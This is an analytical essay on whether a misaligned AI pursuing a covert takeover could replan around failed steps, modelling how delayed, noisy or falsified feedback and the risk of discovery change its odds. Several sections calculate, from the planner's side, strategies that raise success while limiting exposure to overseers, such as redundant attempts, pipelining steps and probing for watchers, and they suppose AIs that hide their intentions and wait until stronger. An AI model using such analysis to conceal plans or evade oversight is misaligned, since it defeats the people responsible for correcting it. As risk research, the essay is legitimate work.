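# Late detection of failures as a limit on replanning in covert AI plans

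## Why replanning matters to the argument about AI takeover, and why it needs feedback

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over human society against people's wishes. Researchers who worry about it mostly have in mind a misaligned AI, a system whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended and which is capable enough to pursue its own goals over a long period. Such a system would have a reason to hide its actions, because people could still switch it off or retrain it. Its plan would be a covert plan, one that works only while the people who could stop it do not know about it.

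An AI's covert plan to take over would probably have several steps. Sceptics find this reassuring because every extra step is another chance to fail. Pessimists answer that a capable planner would replan, which means changing the remaining steps after learning how the earlier ones turned out. This requires the planner to learn what happened while there is still time to respond.

### Multiplying the stages

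The sceptical case starts from the arithmetic of conjunctive plans, which succeed only if every step succeeds. If a plan has five steps, and each has a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has about a 59% chance of success (0.9⁵). At 80% a step, the chance drops to about 33%.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used these two figures in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The reviewer's own estimates were less even. Harms, a MIRI researcher who wrote a long rebuttal, restates them:

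- a 10% chance that nobody ever builds an AI that could seize power
- a 70% chance that ordinary training keeps such AIs from being an existential threat
- a 70% chance that better methods work if ordinary training does not
- a 60% chance that people catch the dangerous AIs and shut them down
- a 20% chance that even uncaught AIs could not defeat humanity

Catastrophe requires all five safeguards to fail, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

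Yudkowsky, and Soares after him, call the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. In the standard example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, or at most 2% overall. According to the entry *multiple stage fallacy* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Trump had passed four of the six stages by late March 2016, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures for the two remaining stages would have implied at most 25%.

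Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's account of how people go wrong when they estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They use absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones, and even those who know better seldom revise their picture of the world as much as they would if they had watched the earlier stages succeed. They also overlook alternative routes that make some of the listed stages unnecessary. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will push any estimate towards zero.

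Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate of the odds of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad case. Kaufman replied that his numbers were conditional, that he saw one main path to revival with no significant alternative, and that listing stages makes a forecaster think through what has to happen. Businesses use the same method to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, and he thinks it works better than guessing the total. He conceded that it is hard to imagine being in a world where the early stages have already succeeded.

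Everyone in this exchange accepts that the probability of several things all happening equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. They disagree about which stages to include and what probabilities to assign them. Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes sound, but holds that the 2.6% estimate contains all three errors. He gives an example of how a modest-looking number can mislead. Someone who puts humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence at 99% for each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable for a year they know nothing about, is committed to a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

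The same dispute surrounds a better-known estimate by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who in 2021 put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% or more. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out its six premises: that powerful AI agents become feasible, that there are strong incentives to build them, that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, that some misaligned ones seek power, that this grows into the disempowerment of humanity, and that such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on those before it, but Thorstad's own version drops the conditions. This doesn't affect his objection, which is about whether AI agents would seek power on that scale at all, but anyone who multiplied the premises in Thorstad's form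 would make the first error Yudkowsky describes. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the 5% figure "much too low" and objected more broadly that many separate routes lead to disaster.

Replanning affects which stages of a plan are optional. Suppose a plan relies on one way of obtaining a resource, and that way fails. If the planner notices and obtains the resource by other means, then the plan only required that some way work in time, and the success of the intended way was optional. Even one spare attempt raises the chance of success considerably, from 80% to 96% if the two attempts are independent and each has an 80% chance of working.

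An AI can make only some of the review's five stages optional in this way, because they are stages of an argument and most are not steps in anyone's plan. Replanning cannot help an AI take over if it was never built or was trained to have harmless goals. Only the last two stages, whether people catch the AI and whether it could win, depend on how well it recovers from setbacks. If perfect replanning removed both obstacles, the reviewer's estimate would rise from 2.6% to 8.1%, about three times as high but still far from the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Even this may overstate the effect of replanning, since the AI that people catch may be an earlier and weaker system than the one that would have to recover. Replanning therefore matters most to readers who already think somebody will probably build a misaligned AI, and who take comfort from the number of things it would then have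 to get right.

### Learning of a failure in time

A planner can work around a failed step only if it learns of the failure before it runs out of time, resources or secrecy. It runs out of time when an opportunity closes or its developers replace it. It runs out of resources when the failed approach has used up what the alternative needed. Secrecy is a limit only for covert plans, and a planner can lose it while it still has plenty of time and resources.

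Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives two examples of how the chance to correct a mistake can disappear. French commanders expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week, which would have left them time to move troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through too quickly for that, and France learned of its mistake too late to correct it. In November 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its failing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact, so they could not send a correction.

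Yudkowsky is writing about humanity, which he thinks will have one real attempt at making superintelligence safe. He does not apply the reasoning to an AI's own plans, but neither example depends on the planner being human. An AI making its first serious attempt at a covert takeover would also be doing something new, its opponents might not give it a second attempt, and it could correct mistakes only by means it had arranged beforehand.

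Engineers distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop execution of a plan. Open-loop execution means carrying out a fixed sequence of actions without using observations made along the way. A boiler on a timer works like this, burning from six to eight every morning however warm the house is. Closed-loop execution means choosing each action based on the observed effects of earlier ones. A boiler with a thermostat works like this, running when the room is cold and stopping when it is warm. Replanning is a more flexible form of closed-loop execution. A thermostat can only turn the boiler on and off, but a householder who finds the boiler broken can borrow an electric heater.

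The distinction between open-loop control, which runs without feedback, and closed-loop control is one of degree. A householder who checks the thermometer once a week is running open-loop for the days in between. Similarly, a plan with a check after every step is still open-loop in practice if each result arrives only after the planner has had to commit to the next step. A sceptic and a pessimist arguing over whether an AI "could replan" may therefore both be right about its abilities and still disagree about the outcome, which depends on when the feedback arrives as well as on what the AI can do with it.

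### Step failure and discovery

A covert plan can go wrong through step failure or discovery. A step failure occurs when a step does not achieve what the plan requires. Discovery occurs when people who could stop the plan learn of it. Either can happen without the other. A step may fail without leaving a trace that others notice, in which case the planner can try again with little loss. An auditor may also find a record of the steps while all of them are going well.

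Discovery is harder to detect than a failed step. A failed step usually involves an object or system that the planner can in principle check, for example by testing whether a machine works. But discovery depends on what other people know, and they can choose to hide it. They might do so to find out how far the plan extends, or to prepare a response that leaves the planner no time to react. Until they act, the planner may be unable to tell whether the plan is still secret or somebody is quietly watching it.

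People who discover a covert AI plan and hide the discovery take a risk, because the plan continues and they may misjudge how close it is to succeeding. A developer that can shut the system down may well prefer to do so immediately. The AI would then get prompt, unambiguous feedback, but it couldn't use it to replan because it would be shut down.

A planner that suspects it has been discovered could try a probing action, which is an action taken mainly to learn something, even if it uses resources or risks exposure. For most step failures, a probe is just a test, but a probe to find out whether anyone is watching gives any watchers more to see and may cause the discovery that the planner was trying to rule out.

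### Late, noisy and falsified feedback

Feedback can be poor in different ways, which need different remedies. Feedback delay is the time between a step succeeding or failing and the planner learning of it. Late feedback may still be accurate. A thermostat at the far end of a draughty house will eventually register the right temperature, but by then the boiler will have overheated the nearer rooms. A planner can deal with delay by waiting for results before it continues, but this slows the plan and, if the plan is covert, gives people longer to discover it.

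Errors in noisy feedback have no consistent direction. For example, a thermostat may read too high when sunlight falls on it and too low when a draught reaches it. The planner can compare several readings, but this requires more checks, and visible checks increase its exposure. Noise may cause the planner to miss real failures, or to abandon a step that was working and spend effort on a replacement it did not need.

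Falsified feedback comes from someone who wants the planner to believe it. For example, a landlord might wire a temperature display to show 21 degrees whatever the room's actual temperature. The tenant can't learn the real temperature by waiting or rereading the display, and needs a thermometer the landlord hasn't touched. A false success report, which signals that a step worked when it did not, can also arise by accident, such as when a program prints "done" after a crash. Deliberate false reports are worse for a planner because an opponent can make several of them agree.

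People who discover a plan have a motive to falsify the planner's feedback and some idea of which reports it relies on. Cautious developers may falsify a little feedback without knowing of any plan, as a trap for AI systems in general, but knowing about a plan makes it much easier to do this well. A planner's information about its steps may therefore become least trustworthy when it most needs to change course.

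This complicates Yudkowsky's point about conditional probabilities. If an AI has really completed four of five covert steps, oversight is probably weaker than expected, and the estimated chance that the fifth step succeeds should go up. An outside forecaster can stipulate that the first four steps worked, but the planner has only reports that they did. Those reports are consistent with weak oversight, but also with overseers good enough to have taken control of them.

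### Three positions on replanning

One view is that replanning largely overcomes the fragility of long plans. It rests mainly on Yudkowsky's warning about stages that only look necessary. Harms similarly argues that the story in which humans stay in power is itself "vulnerable from many directions". Both are discussing the total risk of catastrophe by any route, and neither claims that a particular covert plan would recover from its own failures. But the reasoning can plausibly be extended to a single planner. If an AI can keep far more in mind than a person can, it could pursue many approaches at once, so the failure of one would do little damage and detecting it late would matter less.

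This position depends on the alternatives being reasonably independent. If the same group of people guards every route, whatever defeats one attempt may defeat the next, and a single discovery may expose all of them. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* also describes the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many alternative routes, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and arrives at a very high total. Pessimists who say that the AI "would find another way" often don't say how many other ways there are, or how likely each is to work after the first has failed.

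Others may hold that late detection removes most of the benefit of replanning. A limited search of the published debate found no author who argues this at length. The closest is *The bullseye framework* (2023), in which the blogger and computational physicist titotal says he believes that every plan for world domination will contain steps that no amount of computing can settle in advance, because the planner lacks the right data or the calculation is too large. The planner would have to experiment, which would lengthen the plan, leave room for serious mistakes through bad luck, and give people something to detect. An attempt that failed in the open would also lead people to watch more closely for similar plans.

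Titotal's argument is about how hard it is to get feedback at all. The position here adds that even when feedback arrives, it will often come too late to act on. Delay can waste a lot of work when later steps build on an earlier one that has failed unnoticed. But it only hurts a planner that can't wait. An AI with no deadline, and little chance of being discovered while idle, could wait for each result before taking the next step. Titotal's argument is weaker against such an AI, though the AI's experiments might still give it away.

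The remaining position is that a capable planner would choose plans that need little feedback, so the weaknesses of long covert plans are weak evidence about the plans it would attempt. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky attributes good engineers' success in unforgiving fields to "only trying projects so incredibly straightforward as to be actually possible". He means human engineers, but an AI with the same discipline would choose a short plan, or one that could succeed despite undetected failures, over a long plan whose progress it couldn't easily monitor. If it had no such plan, it could behave well and wait until it was stronger.

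Waiting is also risky for the AI. The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait* considers an AI that hides its intentions until it is sure to win, and suggests that it might lose its chance altogether, because it is still in training and further development may change its present goal. Titotal adds that rival AIs may overtake one that waits. Both predict that this pressure will lead to earlier attempts by less capable systems. Choosing a plan that needs little feedback is also difficult, because the planner has to predict correctly at the start whatever it will not observe along the way. Yudkowsky's own example of the Mars Observer shows how hard that is. NASA understood the relevant physics, had earlier probes to learn from and spent years preparing, but still lost contact with the craft three days before it was due to enter orbit. A superintelligent planner might predict better than NASA did,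 but an AI that feels it must act before it is that capable may have to settle for a plan that depends on feedback it will not get.

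## How late or false reports change the odds of a multi-step plan

An imaginary plan shows how much damage each kind of bad feedback can do. The planner must complete five steps in order, and each attempt at a step has a 70% chance of working. The example can show which quantities matter most, but not how likely an AI takeover is, because nobody has measured these quantities for a real takeover plan.

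With one attempt at each step, the plan succeeds 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A planner that always knew at once whether an attempt had worked, and could retry forever unnoticed, would be certain to succeed eventually. Sceptics and pessimists disagree about where a real plan would fall between these extremes.

### Slow results and a deadline

Suppose that each attempt takes a week, the deadline is 15 weeks away, and the planner waits for each result before acting again. If results are immediate, there is time for 15 attempts, and the plan succeeds if at least five of them work. A feedback delay of d weeks means that each attempt uses up 1 + d weeks. The number of attempts, N, is then 15/(1 + d), rounded down. The chance of success is the sum, for every k from 5 to N, of

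C(N, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the N attempts work. With a one-week delay there are seven attempts. The chance that exactly five would work is 32%, that exactly six would is 25%, and that all seven would is 8%, which makes 65%.

| Feedback delay | Attempts before the deadline | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 99.9% |
| Half a week | 10 | 95% |
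| One week | 7 | 65% |
| Two weeks | 5 | 17% |

The first half-week of delay lowers the planner's chance of success by only five percentage points, because it had far more attempts than it needed. Increasing the delay from one week to two lowers the chance by 48 points. With a two-week delay, the planner receives an accurate report on every step but does no better than if it had received none, because it never has time to act on one. A planner with the same two-week delay but 30 weeks to work with would again have ten attempts and a 95% chance of success, so the effect of a delay depends on the time available.

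The table assumes the planner must have the last result before the deadline. If it only has to finish the last step by then, the one-week case has room for an eighth attempt, which raises the chance of success to 81%. Details like this matter when a plan has few attempts to spare.

### The ceiling set by false success reports

The next case has no deadline and every report is immediate, but some reports are wrong. When an attempt fails, the planner receives a false success report with probability f. After a false report, the planner moves on to the next step and never returns to the failed one, so the plan fails.

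Each attempt now has three possible outcomes. It works, with probability p; it fails and the planner knows, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f); or it fails and the planner believes it worked, with probability (1 − p)f. The planner retries only after a failure it knows about, and the retry has the same three possible outcomes. Retrying therefore goes on until the attempt either works or fails unnoticed, and the chance that the step ends up truly done is

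p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p at 0.7 and f at 0.2, the ceiling is 92% for one step and 66% for all five. With f at 0.5, it is 82% for one step and 38% for all five. More retries cannot raise the ceiling, because the planner retries only the failures it notices, and a single unnoticed failure is enough to ruin the plan. At f = 0.2, a second attempt raises a step's chance of success from 70% to 87%, and a third raises it to 91%. All further attempts together add little more than one percentage point.

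*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same ceiling for language models that produce many answers to a problem and submit one that an automatic checker accepts. Its general formula also covers checkers that reject some correct answers, which lowers the ceiling further. If the planner's reports missed a fifth of its real successes, and it discarded them, the 66% would fall to 60%. This error may do less harm to a planner than to a model answering questions, since a step that worked usually stays done even if the planner repeats it.

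Real checkers can be bad enough for this to matter. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models judging answers to a set of mathematics problems and found that a randomly chosen judge accepted a wrong answer about 51% of the time. These judges were marking another model's work, so an agent checking its own steps in the world may do better or worse.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a limit to the benefit of repeated attempts in programming, where a model can keep writing programs until one passes the available tests. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by a stronger one, because too many of the programs that passed were wrong. When the researchers added a penalty for submitting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero if the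 penalty was high enough.

A more capable planner would fail less often, which raises the ceiling, but its remaining failures may be harder to spot. Iyengar found that, across 17 models writing programs, the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests rose with ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The planner with p = 0.7 and f = 0.2 has a ceiling of 66%. If a better planner had p = 0.9 but f = 0.5, its ceiling would be 76%, compared with 90% if f had stayed at 0.2.

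Whether a second check is worthwhile depends on why the first one goes wrong. If f is 0.5 and the planner moves on only when two independent checks both report success, f falls to 0.25 and the ceiling rises from 38% to 60%. But whatever fools the first check often fools the second. On the mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 51% to 53%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same method cut their acceptance by a quarter.

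Data link engineers deal with this by making the second check a different kind from the first. *A Concatenated Coding Scheme for Error Control* (Lin, 1985) describes a scheme in which one code corrects errors and another looks for errors that the correction missed. The receiver asks for the message again whenever either code shows a problem. NASA adopted one version of the scheme for sending commands to spacecraft. A block can still pass both checks with an error that neither code can detect, and the receiver then doesn't ask for it again.

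Unlike random noise, an opponent who controls the planner's reports can design false ones to pass both codes. This can push f towards 1, where retries are worthless and the plan's chance of success is back at 17%.

### Extra attempts in place of feedback

A planner that gets its results too late, or doesn't trust them, could use open-loop execution with spares, making several attempts at each step at once and moving to the next without checking the results. If the attempts fail independently and one success per step is enough, two attempts per step give the plan a 62% chance of success and three give it 87%. Late or false reports don't affect these odds because the planner doesn't use reports.

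For a covert plan, the spares also give people more to notice. Suppose that each attempt, whether or not it works, independently carries some chance of a discovery that ends the plan:

| Attempts per step | No discovery | 1% per attempt | 5% per attempt | 10% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 16% | 13% | 10% |
| Two | 62% | 56% | 37% | 22% |
| Three | 87% | 75% | 40% | 18% |
| Four | 96% | 79% | 34% | 12% |

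At a 5% risk of exposure, the planner does best with three attempts per step and succeeds 40% of the time. A fourth attempt lowers the odds because the added exposure outweighs the benefit of another try. At a 10% risk, the planner does best with two attempts per step and succeeds only 22% of the time.

Reliability engineers have a similar result for machines with spare parts, where a fault that the system fails to detect and isolate can make the whole system fail. Levitin, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of systems subjected to imperfect fault coverage*, note that adding spares then cannot raise reliability without limit, and Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal redundancies of parallel–series systems in irrelevancy coverage model*, warn that too many may reduce it. According to *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems*, the best level of redundancy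 over a wide range of realistic values is only two where each component has its own fault detection, and four where the system compares its components by voting. The parallel is loose, because a machine's spares do not attract investigators, but in both cases each addition brings a small chance of making the whole plan or machine fail.

Feedback lets a planner get the same result with fewer attempts. *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004), a review of research on firing at targets, gives the example of a shot with a 90% chance of destroying its target. Firing two shots together raises the chance to 99%. Firing once, looking, and firing again only if necessary also gives 99%, but takes 1.1 shots on average. In the imaginary plan, three blind attempts per step make 15 in total, while a planner with immediate and accurate results needs about seven on average. At a 5% risk of discovery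 per attempt, the planner with feedback succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the best blind plan.

Not knowing its results hurts a covert planner even when it has plenty of time, because it has to expose itself more often. Trusting false reports also hurts it. With the same 5% risk and instant retries, false success reports reduce the 70% to 47% at f = 0.2 and to 28% at f = 0.5. When f is above about 0.29, the planner would do better to ignore its reports and attempt every step three times.

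A planner can also combine the two methods. With the 15-week deadline, a one-week delay and the same 5% risk, the plan has a 47% chance of success if the planner waits for the result after each attempt, and 56% if it makes two attempts at a time before waiting. Both beat blind copying. A planner whose reports are moderately late but accurate can therefore recover some of its losses by adding a little redundancy, which makes late feedback less damaging than the first table suggests. Redundancy helps less if reports are false, because when several attempts at one step fail, at least one may be falsely reported as a success.

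*An Analysis of Artillery Shoot-and-Scoot Tactics* finds a similar compromise for guns that can reveal their position to the enemy by firing repeatedly from one place. On a time-critical mission, firing several salvos before moving is often better than moving after the first. Hiding takes time away from the mission, and a planner that minimised its exposure at every step might never finish.

### Failures with a common cause

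All these figures assume that attempts fail independently, and in practice they often don't. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves an average problem from a set of 128 about 27% of the time. Ten tries solve 61% of the problems, compared with the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of them however often it tries.

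*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why failure rates fall more slowly across many problems than on a single one. On a single problem with success chance p, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially, so doubling the number of tries squares it. But if enough problems have a success chance close to zero, the average failure rate across all of them shrinks only as a power of k, such as 1/k, in which case doubling the tries halves it. After many tries, nearly all the easy problems are solved, so the average depends mostly on the hard ones.

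The imaginary plan can include correlated failures by supposing that each step has a 20% chance of being impossible by the chosen method, and that attempts at a possible step work 87.5% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 70% with one attempt, and a plan with one attempt per step still succeeds 17% of the time. But unlimited retries now raise this only to 33%, the chance that all five steps are possible. Three blind attempts per step give 32%, compared with 87% when failures are independent.

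They also weaken the sceptic's argument about delay. With the 15-week deadline, this plan succeeds 33% of the time with immediate results and 31% with a one-week delay. The delay lowers the odds only slightly because retrying adds little to them even when results are immediate. The planner needs a different method, and an early warning could be valuable for finding one, but only if that method does not fail for the same reason. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tended to get stuck on the same problems. Combining the two would have solved an extra 5% of the problems if their failures had been independent, but it solved only an extra 1.6%.

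Someone with many separate tasks can leave the hard ones, but someone carrying out a conjunctive plan can't, because every step has to succeed. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reports that, with a perfect checker and an average budget of one attempt per problem, leaving hard problems raised the share solved from 34% to 81%, compared with staying on each problem until it seemed solved.

Attempts can also be correlated in the planner's favour if it learns from its failures. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) followed repeated attempts to win research grants, to sell start-ups or take them public, and to carry out deadly terrorist attacks. People and groups who eventually succeeded generally did better on their last failed attempt than on their first, although the evidence for start-ups was weak. Yet runs of failure were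 longer than either chance or steady learning would predict. Many never succeeded, and the time between their failures did not shorten as it did for those who went on to succeed. Even they knew they had failed, whereas a planner that receives a false success report has no reason to look for a lesson.

### Carrying on without waiting

The first table also puts the planner at a disadvantage by assuming that it does nothing while waiting for each result. Modiano (2019), in *Lecture ARQ*, lists three ways for a sender to handle messages that may need resending. Under stop-and-wait, it sends one packet and waits for confirmation. Under go-back-N, it keeps sending, and when it learns that a packet failed, it resends that packet and everything after it. Under selective repeat, it resends only the packet that failed.

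A planner can also start steps before earlier results are confirmed. With a two-week delay and a 15-week deadline, stop-and-wait gave a 17% chance of finishing. If later steps are worthless without the earlier ones, the planner can use the go-back-N method, starting each step on the assumption that the last one worked. A failure still takes up three weeks, but a success takes only one, and the chance of finishing with all results confirmed rises to 65%. If the steps do not depend on each other, the planner can start all five at once and repeat any that fail. That leaves time for five rounds and raises the chance to about 99%.

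This helps the planner greatly, and it shows that delay does the most harm when every step builds on the one before. The drawback is again exposure, because under go-back-N one failure can lead to two more weeks of useless activity, any of which people may notice. Changing the method doesn't help with false success reports, because the planner never learns that a step failed.

### No deadline, and discovery that is not fatal

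Having no deadline favours the planner most, because it can then wait out any delay. But a small weekly risk of discovery works much like a deadline. If the risk is 5% a week instead of 5% an attempt, the planner with no deadline succeeds 70% of the time with immediate results, 49% with a one-week delay and 34% with a two-week delay. If people watch less closely and the risk is only 1% a week, it succeeds 81% of the time even with a two-week delay.

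*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses this kind of constant risk to estimate how long large human conspiracies could stay secret. If each of N people has a chance q of revealing the secret in a week, the weekly risk is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Grimes sets q at about 8 in 100 million, which is meant to favour the conspirators. A secret shared by some 53,000 public health staff would then have an even chance of coming out within 171 weeks. The value of q is based on scandals collected from the literature in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which necessarily leaves out conspiracies that nobody exposed. An AI with few human helpers might also leave different traces from a large group of employees. For both reasons, only the form of the model applies to covert AI plans.

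The model is memoryless, so a secret kept for three years is as likely to come out in the next week as a new one. For a covert plan, the risk of exposure could well rise as evidence builds up, which would make waiting worse for the planner. It could also fall if the danger comes from the attempts and the planner does nothing between them.

Discovery may also be less damaging than the table of extra attempts assumes. If only half of all discoveries ended the plan and the rest did no harm, the 40% chance of success with three attempts per step would rise to 60%. The planner would gain even more if people tended to notice either all the attempts at a step or none of them, because extra attempts would then add no risk. With a single 5% risk of discovery for each step, three attempts would give a 67% chance. A planner that relies on reports would gain less, because people who keep quiet about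 a discovery can raise f.

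## What planning theory says about acting on delayed or missing observations

In the retry calculations, a planner with no new observations could only wait, repeat a step or move on. A planner can also estimate the probable current state and act on that estimate. Researchers have studied how far such estimates make up for late or missing observations, often for use in robots, power grids or data networks.

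The basic model in planning theory is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action moves the world from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. The probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so a planner that can see the present state does not need the history. In a five-step plan, for example, the state could be the number of steps actually completed.

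The planner looks for a policy (a rule that picks an action for each state) with the highest expected total reward. A reward t steps in the future usually counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. One can also read γ as the chance that the process continues after each step, so γ = 0.99 means a 1% chance of ending after each step.

### Acting on an old observation

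In the delayed version, the planner at time t sees the state as it was at time t − d. *Blind Decision Making* (Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2020) describes the standard treatment, in which the planner combines the last state it saw and the d actions it has taken since into one larger state. When the next observation arrives, the planner drops the oldest action from the list and adds the newest. From this larger state, it can calculate how likely each possible current state is.

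This turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, but a much bigger one. If the original has |S| states and |A| actions, the new one can have |S| × |A|ᵈ states for a delay of d steps. With 20 states and five actions, a delay of four steps gives 12,500 states, and a delay of ten gives about 195 million. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that planning with a constant delay is NP-hard, so no known method avoids very long calculations in the worst cases.

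One shortcut is to act as if the most likely present state were the true one, but this can be reckless. Suppose a step has a 70% chance of having worked, moving on after a failure would ruin the plan, and repeating the step takes only a day. Moving on suits the most likely state, but repeating the step is better on average. Agarwal and Aggarwal's method, another shortcut, picks the action with the best average result over all the possible present states, and does not need the enlarged list of cases.

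They also report an earlier finding that a delay before actions take effect is equivalent to a delay in observing their results. An AI that must act through slow intermediaries therefore has the same difficulty as one that receives reports late.

A very capable AI could handle far more cases than today's planning programs can, but computing power can't supply information that hasn't arrived. That information may matter a great deal even when the best policy is very easy to find.

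### How much one step of delay can cost

Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models*, give an example with three states. The world starts in a good state, where the right action is to continue, which earns one point. Each time the agent continues, the world moves to a bad state with probability δ, which is at most a half. In the bad state, the right action is to correct, which earns nothing but returns the world to the good state with probability 1 − δ. The wrong action in either state leads to a third state, which earns nothing and has no exit.

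A planner that sees the present state never chooses wrongly. Starting from the good state, its expected total is (1 − γδ)/(1 − γ). With one step of delay, the planner knows only that the world was in the good state a moment ago. The world is probably still there, so the best policy is always to continue, with a probability δ of ruin at each step after the first. The expected total falls to 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). Dividing the delayed total by the undelayed one gives

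(1 − γ) / ((1 − γδ)(1 − γ(1 − δ)))

The middle column of the table gives this ratio at γ = 0.99. The last column is for a version of the problem with one rule changed, so that a wrong action wastes a step and leaves the world in the same state.

| Chance of a slip (δ) | Value kept if a wrong action is fatal | Value kept if it wastes a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 51% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 91% |

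The 51% arises because the delay adds a 1% chance of ruin at each step to the 1% chance that the process would end anyway, so the planner goes on earning for about half as long. If mistakes only waste time, the planner sees its error one step later and corrects it, so the same delay makes very little difference.

Late observation is most dangerous to a plan when mistakes are irreversible. A failed step in a covert plan can often be reversed at first, but perhaps not after the planner has committed to something that depends on it. Discovery of the plan is harder to reverse, because the people who learned of it will not forget it.

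Karamzade and colleagues built this deliberately harsh example to show that even a short delay can destroy almost any share of the achievable value. Nobody knows whether a real covert plan would resemble the middle column or the last.

### Prediction as a substitute for feedback

At δ = 0 the delay does not reduce the planner's performance, because the planner can work out the present state from the last one it observed and its own actions since. Chen and colleagues show that in every MDP where each action has only one possible result, the best delayed policy does as well as the best undelayed one. This assumes that the planner knows exactly how its actions change the state.

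Predicting the current state is a weaker substitute for observing it when the outcomes of actions are more random. Chen and colleagues compared two simulated worlds with the same layout. Moves went as intended 99% of the time in one and 80% of the time in the other. At the longest fixed delay, the loss was about one and a half times as large in the more random world.

The loss need not grow steadily with the delay. In another of their examples, only one of the planner's choices matters. It is between two actions, and the right one depends on a random event shortly before. The delay causes no loss if the planner learns the outcome of that event just in time to choose, but if the delay is one step longer, the planner can only guess and is wrong half the time.

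Predictions over several steps also accumulate errors. Karamzade and colleagues trained programs to control simulated bodies with up-to-date observations, then tested them with late ones, so that the programs had to predict the present from a learned model. A program balancing a pole on a cart scored 992 points at a two-step delay, 980 at ten steps and 512 at twenty. For a running robot, the scores at the same delays were 596, 174 and 120. The robot's score at twenty steps rose to 418 when the program trained with the delay and chose actions directly from the last observation and the actions taken since. A planner can therefore prepare for delay if it can practise under it, but 418 is still about a third below the 633 points that the same method scored at two steps.

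How random a world looks depends partly on what the planner knows. Pryor and Collins point out in *Planning for Contingencies* that a coin toss is uncertain only to someone who doesn't know the forces and distances involved. An AI that understood machines and people better than its developers do would have a smaller δ than a human conspirator in the same position. Pessimists can therefore argue that a superintelligent planner would need less feedback because it would predict more.

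The table shows that even a 1% error rate can halve the value of a plan if errors are fatal. Some events also depend on facts the planner can't access, such as what an auditor decided to inspect this morning. A person trying to stop the plan has a reason to be unpredictable.

A planner must also learn how its environment works. Chen and colleagues prove that learning remains efficient with late observations, but they measure the learner against the best policy available under the same delay, and that policy may itself be poor. Their learner also improves over many episodes and sees everything it missed when each one ends. An AI attempting a takeover might get only one episode. It could practise in a simulation beforehand, but would then depend on how accurately the simulation represents the people who might stop it.

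### Errors that grow before anyone hears of them

Some errors get worse until somebody corrects them. In a basic model from control theory, an error x grows at rate a, and a controller pushes back with strength k in proportion to the error as it was a time τ ago:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

A standard result is that some correction strength k makes the error die away only if aτ < 1, where a is the error's growth rate and τ is the delay. If the error doubles every ten days, a is about 0.069 per day, so the delay must be less than 14.4 days. With a longer delay, a weak correction lets the error grow, and a strong one overcorrects based on outdated observations, causing wider and wider swings.

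The controller also has less room for misjudgement as the delay approaches the limit. k can be anywhere between a and about 2.5a when the delay is 7.2 days, but only between a and about 1.17a when it is 13 days.

A controller that stores its recent corrections can do better, because it can predict the present error instead of reacting to the old one. With an exact model, it could in principle handle any delay. But it can't respond to a new disturbance before observing it, and by then the disturbance has grown by a factor of e^(aτ). If the disturbance doubles every 10 days and the delay is 30 days, it will be eight times its original size.

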